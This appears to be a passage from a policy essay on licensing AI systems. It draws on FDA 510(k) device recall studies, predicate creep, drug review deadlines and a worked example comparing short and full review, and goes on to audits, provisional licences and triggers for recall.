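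American medical devices have the longest record of approval by similarity, through the 510(k) route. In *Medical device recalls and the FDA approval process*, Zuckerman and colleagues (2011) examined 113 recalls between 2005 and 2009 that the FDA thought could involve serious health problems or death. Eighty of the devices (71%) had come through the 510(k) route, 21 (19%) had come through full approval, and 8 (7%) had needed no review. They concluded that the system needed reform.

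However, the short route also handles nearly all devices. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) followed 28,556 devices that reached the market between 2008 and 2017, of which only 310 had full approval. It estimated that 32% of the fully approved devices would be recalled within nine years, compared with 13% of those from the short route. For the most serious recalls, the figures were 5.8% and 0.9%.

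A lower recall rate doesn't show that the short route is safer, because the FDA requires full approval for the riskiest devices and often watches them more closely afterwards. It would probably see more recalls among those devices however well it reviewed them. Recall rates also vary within the short route. Between 2008 and 2023 they were 6.2% for plastic surgery devices and 11.4% for all others, according to *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices Cleared Through the FDA 510(k) Pathway*. To find out how many flaws the short route misses, researchers would have to compare similar devices that took different routes, and neither Zuckerman nor Dubin did that.

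Regulators have sometimes let high-risk medical devices through the short route. Thirteen of the 80 recalled devices from that route belonged to the high-risk class, which is supposed to get full approval, according to *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States and the European Union?*, a systematic review. It also cites a government audit that found the FDA cleared 228 high-risk devices this way between 2003 and 2007. Full approval might have revealed some of the dangers sooner, although the trials might have been too small to detect rare malfunctions.

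Lack of capacity helps explain why so many medical devices go through expedited review. According to an NPR story quoted in KFF Health News' *Study: Expedited Medical Device Reviews Account For Majority Of Recalls*, the FDA lacked the staff and budget to review most new devices fully. An AI authority with too few assessors would be similarly tempted to loosen its entry test for expedited approval whenever its backlog grew. A legislature could guard against this by requiring the authority to publish its reasons for any change to the test.

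Approval by similarity can also pass a flaw from one product to the next. *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023) examined devices cleared through the short route that had the most serious class of recall between 2017 and 2021. Of the 127 with identifiable predicates, 56 (44%) had relied on one that also had a serious recall. Devices cleared by comparison with such a predicate were 6.4 times as likely as matched controls to have a serious recall later. American rules allow manufacturers to use these predicates.

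*Association Between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices Receiving 510(k) Clearance* (2023), a larger analysis of 35,176 devices, found a weaker pattern in the same direction. Of these devices, 11.4% had a recall. The probability of a recall was 9.3 percentage points higher if the predicates had three or more ongoing recalls, and slightly lower if the newest predicate had been on the market longer.

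Some kinds of device are harder to make safely, which could explain part of both results. Even so, an AI authority would lose little by refusing comparisons with a system under investigation. It could also require a licensed system to spend a few months in public use before other developers rely on it for comparison.

Small differences can also add up over a series of clearances, until the latest device has little in common with the first. Researchers call this "predicate creep". *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* lists metal-on-metal hip implants and surgical meshes among the failures that others have linked to it. One mesh on sale before 1976 has 183 descendants, according to *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes*. That analysis covers eleven meshes with more than 100 descendants each, and the FDA's public files contain no clinical data for any of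 them.

The Boeing 737 MAX was also a new version of a product that regulators already knew. American regulators approved it as a variant of the 737, and Boeing employees did part of the checking on their behalf. The aircraft as a whole was similar to earlier 737s, but it had a flight-control system that they lacked, and that system contributed to two fatal crashes.

AI models could creep faster than devices because developers update them more often. Suppose a licensed model succeeds in 10% of attempts at a hacking test, and each update adds three percentage points. After ten updates, it succeeds in 40% of attempts. But testers comparing the original with the first update would need about 1,800 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the three-point difference.

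The authority should compare each update with the last version that had a full review, rather than the one just before it. Buhl and colleagues' sketch of a safety case covers only a certain amount of further training. If that limit applies to the total since the last full review, a developer can't avoid it by dividing one large update into ten small ones.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) examined 950 medical devices that use AI, nearly all cleared by the short route, and found that 60 of them accounted for 182 recalls. Of these recalls, 43% came within a year of clearance, about double the rate for all devices cleared by the short route. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation, after adjustment for manufacturer type, medical specialty and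 year of clearance.

These devices do narrow jobs such as making measurements, and most of their recalls involved errors that a user or manufacturer could eventually notice. Misuse of a general-purpose model might leave nothing for either to notice. The results still suggest that an AI product's problems often appear soon after release, so an authority should concentrate its follow-up checks in the first year.

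### Deadlines and delay

Deadlines can also make reviews worse. In 2008 a team led by Daniel Carpenter of Harvard reported that drugs approved shortly before the FDA's deadlines were more likely to have later safety problems than drugs approved at other times. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, a 2012 follow-up by Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, found that the deadlines cause decisions to cluster just before them.

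Another possible explanation is that difficult applications take longer, so more of them are still undecided as the deadline approaches. Carpenter's team looked for signs of this and, according to Psychiatric Times, found that drugs approved just before the deadline were no more likely than others to be the first of their kind, to have gone to an advisory committee, or to treat conditions that often put people in hospital. That makes this explanation less likely, though a drug can be hard to judge for other reasons.

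The 2008 study suggests that a shorter deadline does not necessarily make a review more efficient. Congress introduced the FDA's deadlines together with fees that drug companies pay for reviews. Carpenter's team suggested that the agency could have become faster with fewer safety problems if Congress had imposed only the fees and the agency had spent them on more scientists. An AI authority funded by fees, as ControlAI proposes, could also use them to hire more scientists instead of relying on deadlines.

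Slow approval also harms people. The FDA's average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 in 2001, according to KFF Health News, so patients could get new drugs about 14 months earlier. This helped patients who needed an effective drug, but it also exposed patients sooner to drugs with undiscovered dangers, so the gain depends on how many of the approved drugs were safe and effective.

Delays in approving AI systems can create safety problems. If an update fixes a security flaw, users remain exposed to it throughout a 180-day review. Developers who expect a long wait may also combine many changes in one application, which makes each change harder to assess. An authority could reduce the harm from delay by letting a small group use the system during the review, much as OpenAI gave trusted partners access to GPT-5.6 while the public waited.

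### The cost of a short route

To illustrate the trade-off of a short route, suppose an authority receives 100 applications in a year, 10 of which have a seriously flawed safety case. The licensing officer sends 70 applications to a short review, including 2 of the flawed ones. Full review takes 180 days and catches 90% of flaws, while short review takes 30 days and catches 40%.

If all 100 applications had a full review, the authority would miss 1.0 flaw on average. With two routes, it would miss 10% of the 8 flaws in full review (0.8) and 60% of the 2 flaws in short review (1.2), which doubles the total to 2.0. In return, 70 applicants would each wait 150 fewer days, saving 10,500 application-days.

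| Policy | Flaws missed in full review | Flaws missed elsewhere | Total missed | Application-days saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full review for all | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Short review for 70 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 10,500 |
| Short review for 70, perfect full review for the rest | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 10,500 |
| Automatic approval for 70 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 12,600 |
| The same full review for all, in 90 days | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 9,000 |

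In this example, letting assessors concentrate on the most dangerous systems, a benefit that supporters of a short route often cite, can't fully make up for the extra flaws the short route misses. Even if full review caught every flaw, the authority would still miss 1.2 flaws on the short route, more than the 1.0 it would have missed by giving every system full review. To get back to 1.0, it would also have to raise the short review's detection rate from 40% to at least 50%. If full review caught only 95% of flaws, the short review would have to catch 70%.

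Each flawed application that the officer sends to the short route adds half a missed flaw on average, because the chance of catching it falls from 90% to 40%. Keeping one of the two flawed applications on the full route would reduce the total from 2.0 missed flaws to 1.5, while raising the full review's detection rate from 90% to 95% would reduce it only to 1.6. Time spent on the entry test may therefore prevent more false approvals than the same time spent on full reviews.

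Whether the short route is worthwhile depends on how much harm the additional flawed system does. The 10,500 days are about 29 years of waiting, and 10,200 of them are spent on sound systems, whose users gain nothing from the delay. To save that much time, most people would accept a chatbot that sometimes gives bad tax advice, but hardly anyone would accept a system that can help an amateur with a biological weapon.

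The entry test is meant to ensure that flaws on the short route are less harmful. If each did a tenth as much damage as a flaw on the full route, the short route would increase expected harm by about 12%, although it doubles the number of missed flaws. But the fraud detector is on the short route because the test missed the feature that makes it dangerous, so its flaw may be as harmful as any that the committee sees.

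In the example, automatic approval is a much worse trade-off than a 30-day review. It saves another 2,100 application-days but lets through another 0.8 flawed systems. That is about 2,600 days saved per additional flawed system, a quarter of the figure for the 30-day review. A brief review by one assessor is therefore worthwhile even if it misses more than half of all flaws.

Speeding up the full review compares well with the two-route policy. If the authority could complete every full review in 90 days without losing accuracy, it would save 9,000 application-days. Hurried assessors would probably be less accurate, but they would still miss fewer flaws than under the two-route policy if they caught more than 80%. The obstacle is finding enough assessors. An authority that can hire them should consider speeding up its full review before it widens the short route.

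The 40% is the example's weakest figure, because neither the device studies nor the drug studies measure how many flaws a shorter review misses. The authority would have to measure this, for instance by adding practice cases to the short route without telling the assessors.

### Audits, expiry dates and recall to full review

Random audits catch few flaws directly. If the authority randomly picks a tenth of the short-route applications, seven in the example, and fully reviews them before deciding, it catches on average 0.1 more flaws and loses 1,050 of the saved days. Abandoning the short route altogether would lose the same number of days per extra flaw caught.

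Audits are mainly meant to show whether the entry test works, and seven a year are too few for that. If 2 of the 70 applications were flawed, the auditors would have only a 17% chance of finding at least one in a year, so finding none would be almost no evidence that the test works. Auditing half of the applications would raise the chance to 70%. A small authority might need several years of audits before it could trust its entry test, and it should keep the short route narrow until then.

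Audits can also discourage developers from understating what their systems can do, but a 10% chance of discovery deters only if the penalty is severe. The authority could add targeted audits of developers whose earlier declarations turned out to be wrong. These audits would probably find more flaws than random ones, but the authority couldn't use them to estimate how common flaws are across the whole route.

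Expiry dates deal with flaws that the expedited review misses. Lee and colleagues suggest time-limited clearances that lapse unless the manufacturer provides confirming data. One of them, Tinglong Dai, told MedTech Dive that the FDA might revoke a clearance after five years if there was still no public evidence that the device worked. Five years is late for AI devices. Lee and colleagues estimate that 3.4% are recalled within one year, 6.5% within three and 8.2% within five, so about four-fifths of the devices recalled within five years have already been recalled by the end of the third. Developers may replace a general-purpose model within months, so its expedited licence would need to expire even sooner.

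The earliest useful expiry date for a provisional licence is the day a full review would have ended. The authority could grant the licence after the 30-day review and continue with the full one. Developers would still save all 10,500 days. If the full review found everything the short review found, the authority would end up missing 1.0 flaw, the same number as if every system had a full review. On average, one more flawed system would be on the market for 150 days before the authority withdrew it.

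Provisional licences shorten the wait, but the assessors still have to carry out 100 full reviews. The licences may also create pressure to approve. Once millions of people use a system, withdrawing it means taking it away from them, and the developer will argue that nothing has gone wrong so far. The Nimrod's 30 years of flying had a similar effect on the people who wrote its safety case.

Monitoring after release is necessary even for systems that had a full review. More than a third of the high-risk therapeutic devices that the FDA approved during a ten-year period later had serious recalls, according to RAPS's *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls of high-risk medical devices*. The researchers found no consistent features of the devices or of the evidence submitted before approval that predicted which devices would be recalled, so a longer review might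 not have identified them.

The FRONTIER Act relies heavily on monitoring. The bill requires each very large developer to retain an independent verifier, which can see unredacted records at any time. If the verifier concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. The Secretary can then suspend the model's development or deployment.

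That power is meant for emergencies, so an authority also needs a way to send a system back to full review when the evidence is worrying but does not point to an imminent catastrophe. It could publish a list of events that trigger this review, such as a serious incident, a dangerous capability found in a later test, or a use that the safety case did not cover. For the fraud detector, a bank's report that the model had written a working attack would qualify. The authority could then restrict the product to its existing customers while the assessors examined it.

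Fixing a problem can take much longer than finding it. Of the 182 recalls of AI medical devices, 108 were still unresolved when Lee and colleagues finished their study, and 20 of those had been open for more than three years. A trigger for full review should therefore set a deadline, and the licence should lapse if the authority has not renewed it by then.

The authority should also record which licensed system each application relied on. If it later finds a flaw in that system, it can recall every system approved by comparison with it. Without the record, assessors would have to check every licensed system for the same flaw. Dozens of systems might have been approved by comparison with a popular model, and the assessors would have to start with those that have the most users or the fewest safeguards.

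Expiry and recall work only if the developer can withdraw the system, which it can't do once it has published the weights. An application to publish weights should therefore go to full review, however small the change from the licensed version.
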